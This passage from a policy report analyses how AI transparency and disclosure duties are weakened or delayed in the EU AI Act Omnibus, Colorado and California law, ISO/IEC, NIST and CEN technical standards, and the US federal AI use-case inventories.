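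The marking requirement has the shortest delay. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a way that software can detect. Systems launched since August 2, 2026 had to comply from the start, and older ones had until December 2. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission and the Council wanted six months, Parliament wanted three, and they settled on four. The loss of transparency is limited but permanent, because nobody can go back and mark the images and recordings that older systems produced in those months.

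The change to monitoring affects regulators more than the public. Providers of high-risk systems must still collect information on how their systems perform after sale and include a monitoring plan in their technical documentation. Under the 2024 Act, the Commission was to set a binding template for these plans. It will now publish a voluntary one, three months before the first high-risk rules take effect. The European Parliament and Council of the EU argue that this lets companies fit their monitoring to their own organization. However, a regulator comparing the plans of ten recruitment tools may find that each uses a different format.

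### What a delay costs

The sixteen-month delay means that the maker of a high-risk recruitment tool doesn't yet have to give employers the required instructions, which cover the tool's accuracy and known risks. Employers don't yet have to tell applicants or workers that they are using the tool, and neither the maker nor the employer yet has to keep the automatic logs that the Act requires. The missing logs are the hardest loss to make up, because a company can still write better instructions in 2028 but can't reconstruct a record it never kept of a decision made in 2027.

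Some tools will remain exempt from the rules for much longer. The Act generally doesn't apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. By postponing the start date by sixteen months, legislators extended this exemption to products that enter the market during that time. The Omnibus also clarifies that a company that lawfully sells a single copy of a tool before December 2, 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The EDPB and EDPS had objected to this kind of exemption in 2021.

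How many tools benefit will depend on what counts as a significant change. Companies revise most AI products often, so a strict reading would bring many of them under the rules fairly soon. Under a looser reading, companies would have a reason to keep old systems in use. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but private employers have no such deadline.

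The case for waiting is that the technical standards were late. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the details to these standards. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. The national authorities and the bodies that check products were also late. The European Parliament and Council of the EU concluded that keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. A company that had guessed at the requirements in 2026 might have had to test and document its system again once the standards appeared. Disclosures made without a common method would also have been hard to compare.

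This is a good argument for postponing technical requirements, but a weaker one for postponing notices. An employer doesn't need a standard on accuracy to tell an applicant that software ranked her. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some of the reasons for delay were "at least partially objective" but asked the legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. The legislators postponed them all together. One reason to postpone notices too is that an employer can't tell whether it must give one until it knows whether the tool is high-risk, and the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on that question when it proposed the delay. That would justify waiting for the guidelines, which is a shorter wait than for a full set of standards.

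By fixing the dates, the legislators also rejected the strongest version of the argument. If the standards are still unfinished in December 2027, the duties will apply anyway, unless the EU amends the Act again.

### Exemptions for products, and some new duties

Many high-risk systems are parts of products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Parliament had proposed a much larger exemption, which would have taken all these sectors out of the Act's direct reach and left AI requirements to the product laws. The Council of the EU (2026) reported in its negotiating mandate no support among governments for this, because the sectors "would be largely exempted from the high-risk rules" for the foreseeable future.

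The final law moves AI requirements into sector-specific law only for machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028, including technical documentation, instructions for users and reports of serious incidents. But the list of articles to carry over leaves out Article 26, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. The recital on machinery doesn't mention this omission. Machinery law mainly governs manufacturers, so the notice to workers is unlikely to reappear there, though employment law may still require a similar one.

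For the other product sectors, the Commission can set aside individual requirements where a product law gives equal or better protection. It must decide which by August 2, 2027, and Parliament or the Council can block its decisions. The requirements it may limit include technical documentation, record-keeping and the information that providers give deployers. The legislators required that the overall level of protection not fall, but this safeguard concerns health, safety and fundamental rights. A product law could therefore protect patients equally well while letting providers tell hospitals less about the AI in a scanner.

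The 2024 Act allowed small and medium-sized businesses to use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The Omnibus extends this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category. The EDPB and EDPS replied that headcount is a poor guide to harm, since a small company can sell software that affects many people.

The Omnibus strengthens disclosure between companies. If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk system, the original provider must now supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The 2024 Act already required cooperation but was less specific, and breaches can now lead to fines. A provider can still avoid the duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Australia's guidance, by contrast, weakened disclosure between companies by letting deployers tell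 their suppliers less.

The public also gains information from the AI Office, which now supervises more systems, including those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. When the office finds that a company has broken the rules, or makes a company's promises to comply legally binding, it must publish the decision, with the company's name and any penalty. The public can learn from these decisions about violations the office has found, while outsiders can use the database to look for any it has missed.

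The 2024 Act let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, demand documents directly from companies. They now have to go through the authority that supervises the product, although they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The legislators also required supervisors to respond without undue delay, as the data protection authorities had asked.

### Colorado and California

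Colorado used the same three methods as the EU. Its legislators postponed the 2024 act, then replaced it with one that covers fewer systems and requires less detail after a refusal. They also removed the public website statement, whereas the EU kept a public entry for exempt systems but removed the reasons from it.

Colorado's 2026 act still requires employers, lenders and insurers to notify people. Its stricter record-keeping rules for developers apply to makers of decision software, most of whom have never trained a large model. The act therefore doesn't fit the broader shift some people see in the United States, from duties on everyone who uses AI in important decisions to duties on the few companies that build the largest models.

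California doesn't fit it either, because its two best-known AI safety bills, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener, focused on large developers from the start. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish a redacted copy; give the attorney general the full text on request | Publish a framework, with redactions |
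| Results | Publish a redacted report of a yearly independent audit | Publish a report with each new model, including a summary of risk assessments |
| Serious incidents | Tell the attorney general within 72 hours | Tell the state's emergency office within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Models used inside the company | No separate report | Send the emergency office regular summaries of catastrophic risk |
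| Main duties beyond disclosure | Be able to shut a model down; don't release one that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Follow the published framework |

SB 53 mostly replaced rules about conduct with rules about disclosure, but outsiders lost an important source of information, the independent audit. An amended version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The public will now read what a company reports about its own tests, including how far it involved outside evaluators, without an auditor's report to compare it with. In return, SB 53 requires a report for every new frontier model and a justification for material changes to the framework. It also requires companies to tell the state about risks from models they use internally, which SB 1047 did not separately require.

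Whether SB 53 counts as a weakening depends on the baseline, as it does for Colorado's 2024 act. SB 53 has weaker verification requirements than SB 1047, which never became law, and allows more time to report most incidents, but almost everything in it is new compared with the law in force in California in 2025.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. SB 53 still relies on size. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and applies its fullest duties only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom's reasons for the veto don't support this narrower focus on large models, and would have been a better argument for rules like Colorado's.

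Other states show some evidence of a shift. In March 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill resembling Colorado's, and that December New York enacted a law on large developers. But California's new rules on automated decisions add duties for deployers. The pattern is clearer in the EU, at least in timing. Its duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, while legislators postponed the duties for recruiters, banks and schools that use high-risk systems.

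The case for putting developers first is reasonable. A handful of companies make the models that thousands of products depend on, and they know things about training and testing that their customers can't find out. A small employer that buys a screening tool may not know which model it contains or how the developer tested it. Large developers can also afford the work, and a regulator can read a dozen frameworks more easily than notices from every employer in the state. If the main worry is a catastrophe caused by a very capable model, its developer is the right company to ask.

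But a developer's report can't make up for a missing notice, because it gives different information to different people. The nurse whose CV went into the wrong folder would learn nothing useful from a framework on biological weapons and cyberattacks. The developer of the underlying model probably doesn't know that the hospital uses it, what instructions the tool's maker gave it, or that nobody opens the folder, and only the tool's maker and the hospital could tell her these things.

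## How technical standards treat disclosure

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the supporting technical standards were late. Those standards will determine much of what companies record and whom they tell. For example, the AI Act requires automatic logs and instructions for use, but most providers will use the standards to decide what these should contain.

### How a standard is made

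ISO writes its AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under the ISO/IEC directives, the main stages are a proposal for new work, a committee draft, an enquiry draft and a final draft. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, send experts and vote.

Two European organizations, CEN and CENELEC, use a similar process. A committee finishes a draft, anyone can comment on it through a national body during a public "enquiry", and the 34 national members vote. If the European Commission requested the standard to support a law, it then reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow this "harmonised" standard are then presumed to comply with the legal provisions it covers.

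### "Shall", "should" and "may"

Drafters have to follow fixed rules on verbs. ISO tells them to use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permission. "Can" expresses a possibility. Suppose a committee agrees that customers ought to know an AI system's limitations. It could write this principle into a standard in several ways (the wording is invented):

| Form | Wording | What a company claiming to follow the standard must do |
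|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "The provider shall tell customers the system's known limitations." | Tell them |
| Recommendation | "The provider should tell customers …" | Nothing, though the standard advises telling them |
| Permission | "The provider may tell customers …" | Nothing |
| Possibility | "Information on limitations can help customers." | Nothing |
| Definition | "Limitation: condition in which a system performs poorly" | Use the word in this sense |

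A change from "shall" to "should" therefore makes a duty optional, as the change from "commit to" to "encouraged" did in the EU code.

Drafters apply these rules strictly in CEN's draft standard on logging. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* copies the AI Act's definition of an AI system but replaces "may" with "can", because "may" in a standard grants permission.

Weaker wording can still matter in court. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) warn that judges or contractual partners could conclude that a company knew of non-binding content and had to follow it. They advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it isn't, to consider leaving the content out. Leaving it out would make standards clearer but would also remove recommendations that customers can cite when asking for information.

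### ISO/IEC 42001 and its optional controls

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to manage AI. Independent bodies can certify that an organization follows it. The main text is mostly requirements, but an organization doesn't have to adopt all 38 of the controls, or specific safeguards, listed in an annex.

The organization first assesses its AI risks and decides which controls it needs. It then checks the annex for any it has overlooked. Finally, it writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the necessary controls and justifies what the organization included and excluded. It can exclude a control because it judged the control unnecessary in its risk assessment or because no outside rule requires it.

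Four of the controls concern information for outsiders. An organization that adopts them must:

- determine what information users need and provide it
- give people a way to report harm from the system
- plan how to tell users about incidents
- work out and document its obligations to report information to interested parties

None of the four controls requires publication. Only the first directly requires the organization to give anyone information, and the organization decides what information is necessary. The second brings in information from outside. The fourth requires no new disclosure because it only has the organization identify its existing duties.

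Certification can therefore turn disclosure into record-keeping for an auditor. A hospital buying software from a certified supplier sees the certificate. If the supplier excluded the control on incidents, the reason is in the statement of applicability, which the standard doesn't require the supplier to publish or show to customers. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and concludes that it is hard to assess through audits and certifications whether organizations really follow the standards. Standards that prescribe procedures are easier to check than those that prescribe results, but Schiff warns that they can lead to box-ticking compliance.

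Without certification, however, there might be no record at all. The auditor comes from outside the company, customers can demand the statement as a condition of purchase, and a regulator may be able to obtain it later. The control on user information also requires companies to give users some information. The objection is therefore strongest for the reasons companies give for excluding controls, which outsiders rarely see. Certifiers could require companies to publish their statements with little extra effort, although some companies would probably write vaguer justifications for a public audience.

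An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show compliance with the AI Act either. The European Commission judged the standard unsuitable for meeting the Act's quality management system requirement, citing "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) confirms that CEN and CENELEC considered adopting the standard without intending it to support the Act.

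### ISO/IEC 12792 and a common vocabulary

ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), numbered 12792, is the standard most directly about transparency. It sorts the information someone could give about an AI system into four levels:

- context, such as labor practices and environmental effects
- the system, such as its purposes, limitations and the uses its maker rules out
- the model, such as its algorithm and the computing hardware
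- the datasets, such as their origin, biases and preparation

This list is broader than those in most laws and includes, for example, the pay of the people who labeled the data. But listing an item does not oblige anyone to disclose it. The standard's scope is to "assist" organizations in identifying and addressing needs for transparency, and its guidance on using the taxonomy says only that all four levels "can be considered".

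A section on constraints lists several reasons for withholding information. Releasing source code is "not appropriate" if it includes proprietary code, a contract may prevent a company from naming who funded a dataset, and revealing labelers' pay may conflict with privacy. An organization can also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each item and set the level of transparency it considers appropriate. Some of these exceptions are sensible, but the organization applies them itself, and the section includes no instruction to record what was withheld or why. ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter on this point because it requires a justification for each excluded control.

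The standard is also inconsistent about what transparency means. Its introduction describes transparency as stakeholders receiving relevant information, while a later clause describes it as appropriate information being "made available to relevant stakeholders". Both descriptions cite the same passage of an earlier standard. A report posted on a website that no customer knows about meets the second description but not the first.

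The case for a taxonomy is that shared terms make disclosures easier to use. Genovesi and colleagues found no two texts with fully compatible conceptions of transparency, so companies could follow different texts and produce reports that a buyer can't compare. With a common list, a hospital choosing between two tools can look up "precluded uses" in both documents and notice if the entry is blank in one of them. The taxonomy also lets companies reuse documentation. The maker of a recruitment tool can refer to the documentation of the general-purpose model inside it and leave out advice about unrelated uses, though a warning against using the model for recruitment would still be relevant.

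This argument holds for information that companies already publish. A vocabulary doesn't give a company a reason to publish more, and a supplier can defend a blank field as "not appropriate". The taxonomy has more effect when someone else makes disclosure mandatory. A hospital could require in its contract that the supplier provide the items on data origin and bias, and a legislature could require the same by law.

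### The NIST framework

NIST issued two drafts of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2022, so changes in its wording are easier to trace than in most ISO standards.

| Version | How it treats transparency |
|---|---|
| First draft, March 2022 | A guiding principle, alongside fairness and accountability; a remedy for the imbalance of information between a system's operators and its users |
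| Second draft, August 2022 | Part of a characteristic of trustworthy AI, paired with accountability |
| Version 1.0, January 2023 | The same pairing; information should suit the stage of the system's life and the recipient's role or knowledge |

All three versions cover a wide range of information, from training data to who decided to deploy a system. The main loss was the explanation that operators know more than users, which gave a reason for disclosure. The final wording about roles and knowledge could help a patient get an explanation she understands, but a company could also cite it to justify telling her less than it tells an engineer. The framework never imposed a binding duty, so the revisions didn't make one optional. The final text has organizations examine and document risks related to transparency, but they don't have to publish the results.

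In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST does not appear to have published a revised version since. The deletions could remove prompts to document a system's environmental impact, though they would not necessarily affect the passage on transparency.

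NIST has also written a "zero draft" on documentation for AI systems and data, an early text meant to give standards committees a starting point. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) reports on a session where companies and NIST discussed this work. One idea was a universal template with shared fields and definitions, plus "profiles" that specify how the fields apply in sectors such as finance or health care. Partnership on AI also wants plain-language examples, because it considers transparency "performative" when readers can't interpret the information. Profiles would make the documents more relevant, but they could make it harder for buyers to compare products across sectors.

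### European standards that merged and split

The European standards could have more legal force than any of these texts. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asked the two bodies to cover logging, transparency and human oversight as separate areas. JTC 21 first combined all three in one draft, then separated them in 2026.

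| Date | Logging | Transparency | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to February 2026 | Part 1 | Part 1 | Part 1 |
| March 2026 | Presumably Part 1 | Part 3 | Part 3 |
| July 2026 | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |

Project pages at Serbia's standards institute, ISS, show the first two stages. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025) lists the combined draft, and the 2026 page of the same title shows transparency and oversight together in a new part. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists three separate parts.

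The split gives transparency its own document, so national bodies can comment and vote on it without also having to accept or reject the text on logging. The stated scope also changed, from "high-level horizontal requirements" in the combined draft to "requirements" for each subject in the separate drafts. The European Commission had criticized the drafts' structure and level of technical detail when it reviewed them in February 2025, which may explain the change.

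DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness in earlier drafts, so an old reference to Part 2 now leads readers to the wrong subject, much as the Australian crosswalk did. In this case, the renumbering gave transparency more prominence.

The logging draft turns a general duty into a specific one by using "shall" to require systems to record events automatically throughout their life. The provider determines how much traceability the system needs. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its source. The logs are meant to let an authority or the provider verify how the system worked and to help deployers monitor it, but these recipients do not include the people affected by the system.

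For some of its requirements, the draft relies on three other standards, including ISO/IEC 24970 on logging. That standard was itself a final draft in June, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described the two texts. When a standard cites another without a date, the latest edition applies. A committee can therefore change a requirement by revising the cited text, just as NIST could once have changed what counted as reasonable conduct in Colorado.

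The transparency standard will probably have to leave organizations less discretion than ISO/IEC 12792 does. The European Commission checks whether a harmonised standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A text that lets each organization weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure would be unlikely to pass.

### Speeding up the work

CEN plans to publish the logging standard on May 30, 2027, about six months before the first high-risk rules apply. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well. In that case, the committee will address comments from the enquiry in the second edition. A trade union that asks for workers to receive more information may therefore have to wait for that edition, by which time companies will have built their systems around the first. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional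 and temporary, and say the enquiry remains open to everyone.

National members can still stop a draft at the enquiry stage. ETUC reports that the quality management standard, EN 18286, received 1,288 comments and failed to get enough support, either by number of countries or by population. The committee revised it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to July 12, 2026.

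### Who writes the standards, and who can see the drafts

JTC 21 had 195 eligible participants in spring 2025, and 146 of them answered a survey about who they were. The European Commission reports that civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had complained that a few large companies dominated the work.

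The survey figure doesn't settle the dispute, because a quarter of the participants didn't answer and ETUC cautions that the sample may not be representative. "Independents" could also include consultants with industry clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients. Outsiders can't check this because the committee's online platform identifies experts only by the national body that appointed them. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to attend meetings and draft text.

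Groups representing small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers do take part, with EU funding. The consumer group ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, and the trade union confederation ETUC receives €366,000. A small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers but don't vote.

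The committee's working papers are closed to the public. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the participating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who contributed information. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas, because they have no legal effect, and that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission also rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its expert groups, on the grounds that they would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. That is a reasonable objection to excluding companies, but it doesn't justify keeping their experts' affiliations secret.

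Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and lists of participants. In November, she found no maladministration, according to the case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. But she asked the Commission to improve transparency around the drafting (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

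For now, nobody outside the committee can count the changes to these standards as Zhu did. DIN sells the logging draft from €90.50 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), so buyers will be able to compare it with the final text. They can already do the same for ISO/IEC 12792, whose 2024 draft was also sold. But the copyright notice on 12792 forbids posting any part of it online without permission, so a researcher couldn't freely publish a complete redline. Titles and scopes show that JTC 21 moved transparency into its own document, but not whether any "shall" became a "should" in the process, or who asked for the change.

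## Public records of AI used by governments

The committees that write AI standards keep their drafts mostly closed, but several governments publish records of the AI they use. These records describe real systems, sometimes by name and in fixed fields, so readers can compare them from year to year.

Information can be missing from a public record of government AI because the government removed a field from the form, an agency left a field blank, or an agency never listed the system. Comparing versions of the rules reveals only the removed fields. Finding blank fields requires reading the entries, and finding unlisted systems requires another source, such as a contract or an older record.

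### The US inventories

President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their uses of AI in December 2020, and Congress later wrote the duty into law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, decides what the lists contain. Its policy under President Biden was *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. Under President Trump, OMB replaced it in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) calls such memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into structures and procedures.

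Both policies require agencies to publish an inventory every year. Each entry covers one "use case", meaning AI put to a particular purpose, so the same product can appear several times. Neither policy requires the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies to list individual uses, and most basic research is exempt. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the new policy also kept the chief AI officers and governance boards set up under the old one. The inventory form, however, changed a good deal.

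### The form in 2024 and 2025

OMB lists the fields in separate instructions, *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) and *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). The 2024 form has 47 fields and the 2025 form has 32, though no entry needs all of them. The table shows the changes that matter most to outsiders. The first seven rows and the row on operators and fail-safes apply only to systems in the riskier categories.

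| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | How the agency tells people that they are dealing with AI | Dropped |
| Human alternative | Whether people can opt out | Dropped |
| Unequal performance | Steps to find and reduce disparities between demographic groups | Dropped |
| Autonomy | Whether the AI can take significant action without direct human involvement | Dropped |
| Appeals | Whether people can contest the outcome | Kept |
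| Risks | Key risks and how the agency identified them | Potential impacts and how the agency identified them |
| Testing | Tests in operational or real-world settings | Tests before deployment |
| Supplier | Contract number | Vendor's name |
| Data | Agency-owned data used to train or test the model | Any data used to train or test it |
| Privacy | Whether the agency's privacy official has assessed the risks | Link to the privacy assessment, if public |
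| Operators and fail-safes | – | Whether operators have training and the system has a fail-safe |

Many of the other dropped fields were of little use to the public, such as how long agencies waited for developer tools and whether they got timely answers to requests for computing resources. Some changes are improvements. A vendor's name is more useful to readers than a contract number, because they can search for it across agencies without having to look up the contract. OMB also now directs agencies to write in plain language where appropriate, when before it only encouraged them to.

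The four dropped fields at the top of the table would have shown a person how an agency treats people like her. OMB removed at least two of them because agencies no longer had the duties those fields tracked. In 2024, the questions on risk covered whether an agency was following the practices in M-24-10, which included notice and, where practicable, a human alternative. Neither is among the seven minimum practices in M-25-21, although agencies should offer both in pilots when possible. Agencies must still consider unlawful discrimination in an internal impact assessment, but the inventory shows only whether they have completed one.

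The 2025 instructions also limit the risk questions to fully deployed systems, a condition the 2024 instructions don't state. This excludes a large part of the inventory from those questions. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) estimates that nearly 60 percent of the uses for which agencies reported a stage were still pilots or in development.

### One category instead of two

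M-24-10 had agencies flag AI as "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting" or both. M-25-21 merged these into one category, "high-impact" AI. This category covers systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, employment, health or access to government services.

It is not entirely clear whether the new test in M-25-21 raised the threshold. Brookings contrasts it with a 2024 test that covered AI used to "control or significantly influence" outcomes, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that M-24-10 already defined rights-impacting AI by the "principal basis" test. Both are right, because M-24-10 used the broader phrase for its list of uses that agencies had to presume were risky. M-25-21 applies the narrower "principal basis" test to that list too. An agency that used AI to influence a benefits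 decision had to explain under M-24-10 why the system did not belong in the category, but can now argue that the presumption never applied.

Agencies have applied the new test inconsistently. The 2025 inventory includes 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact but then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told the federal technology site that "principal basis" is hard to apply because most such systems inform a human decision. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the process.

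FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services classified only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, after removing the label from several others. FedScoop also found agencies changing labels around April 3, 2026, the deadline for making high-impact systems comply with the minimum practices or switching them off. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, decided that an AI records management system was not high-impact after all. That may well be correct, since records management doesn't sound dangerous, but the deadline gave agencies an obvious motive to relabel. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded in September that the agency needed better classifications for high-impact uses.

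An interpretation can narrow the high-impact category further without changing the policy. M-25-21 presumes that AI used in hiring for federal jobs, including "pre-employment screening", is high-impact. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. It reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates will plainly affect who gets hired, and agencies would not have to test it or assess its impact. Agencies also wouldn't have to answer the inventory's risk questions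 about such a tool.

### One FBI system in two inventories

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, agencies classified 175 (85 percent) as high-impact in 2025. They downgraded 32, mostly because the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision, and upgraded eight they had not flagged before, including some in medical billing and diagnosis.

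The downgraded uses include machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. Someone named in a reported threat might want to know how the FBI handles such reports. The FBI may withhold legally protected details, but the information that person was entitled to under the forms differed each year.

| Question | 2024 form | 2025 form |
|---|---|---|
| What is the AI for, and what does it produce? | Required | Required |
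| Does the agency consider it a risk to rights or safety? | Yes | No |
| What could go wrong? | Required | Not required |
| Has anyone tested it or reviewed it independently? | Required | Not required |
| Can she contest the outcome? | Required | Not required |

The system is still in the inventory and most of the questions are still on the form, but those questions no longer apply to the system. A researcher who compared only the two forms would see that OMB dropped the question on opting out but miss this larger loss.

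Some agencies have made their decisions about which AI uses are high-impact easier to check. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory has a field for its chief AI officer's reasons for classifying a use as high-impact or not, according to DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial search tool. M-25-21 requires every agency to publish a summary and justification when it decides that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't. The 2024 instructions required agencies to publish only a list of such decisions. By contrast, the EU removed companies' reasons from its public database.

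### How many uses agencies report

The number of entries rose from 710 in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the latest annual increase at 105 percent, while Brookings puts it at 69 percent. GovExec uses the first 2024 count of 1,757, which omitted agencies that published late. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a fuller 2024 total of about 2,133, so 69 percent is the better figure.

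Even that increase overstates the growth in the government's use of AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. It had started to list research and development uses that it previously left out. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase, and its share mostly reflects greater transparency rather than greater use of AI.

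Flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, but their share fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent. Neither change shows whether the new category is weaker, because NASA added hundreds of research projects, which would have lowered the share anyway, and agencies adopted more AI, which would have raised the total. The matched entries are better evidence, and they show a modest net loss of 24 flagged uses. But they cover only 207 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024. The other 144 or so may have ended, changed their names or dropped off the list.

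Better record-keeping would make it easier to track each AI use from year to year. Agencies give each use an identification number, but OMB lets them delete that column from the public version, as it did in 2024. The consolidated files for 2023 and 2024 also left out the numbers, so Brookings had to match entries by name.

### Blank fields

More than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lack some of the required information on managing risk, according to Brookings. For most of these systems, missing answers are a more immediate problem than the removal of questions. Friedler noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact uses than any other agency, explained in 2024 how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses but gave less detail in 2025. She acknowledged that the department might be taking just as much care without publishing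 the details.

Agencies have left information out of their AI inventories before. In an earlier review, GAO, the federal audit office, told fifteen agencies to add required information. The 2024-format entry for *AI-Assisted Data Entry*, a health department tool that digitizes paper forms, lists the stage as "Operation and Maintenance" but has "N/A" for the date it went into use and for whether a contractor built it.

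An incomplete entry can still be revealing. In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement listed Mobile Fortify, an app its officers were already using, as high-impact. According to FedScoop, the entry showed that the agency had not finished the impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. If the form had lacked these fields, or if the agency had not listed the app, the inventory would not have shown that the agency deployed a high-impact system before it finished assessing it. Homeland Security published an update on its risk practices in July, more than three months after the deadline, and FedScoop reports that some of the changes raised more questions than they answered.

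### Systems that are not on the list

The FBI's 2023 inventory included Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service that can recognize faces, but the Justice Department's 2024 inventory did not, as FedScoop noted. The 2024 instructions told agencies to keep retired uses on the list and mark them as no longer in use, so the FBI should have left the entry in place if it had only stopped using the service. It could have removed the entry because the use no longer met the criteria for inclusion, or withheld it for legal reasons, but readers can't tell which. According to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, the department says it withholds some information from its 2025 inventory too, although the FBI's entries rose from 19 to 50 and include facial recognition.

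The 2025 instructions make such gaps harder to notice. An agency can now drop a retired use from its inventory after listing it once, in the year after the use ends. Anyone who later wants to know what software an agency was using when it refused a claim will have to find an old copy of the inventory.

OMB also dropped a 2024 requirement that the Defense Department and agencies with secret uses publish aggregate figures on the AI they weren't listing individually. The 2025 instructions have an equivalent only for withheld systems that an agency has excused from a risk practice. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* found no publication date for the figures, so it isn't clear how much the public has lost. The inventories also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team set up in 2025.

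Agencies can now also report twenty common uses of commercial AI software collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing reports and transcribing meetings, as long as none is high-impact. Merging these entries is sensible, because separate entries for the same word processor would make the systems that matter harder to find. The change also led some agencies to publish lists of their commercial AI products for the first time. But a collective entry for "summarizing a lengthy report" doesn't show whether an official is condensing a policy paper or a caseworker is condensing someone's file.

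### Australia's transparency statements

Australia has no public list of individual government AI systems. Since February 2025, most federal agencies have had to publish an "AI transparency statement" that describes in general terms how they use and oversee AI. The statements are mandatory, unlike the government's guidance for business, but an agency that doesn't publish one faces no penalty.

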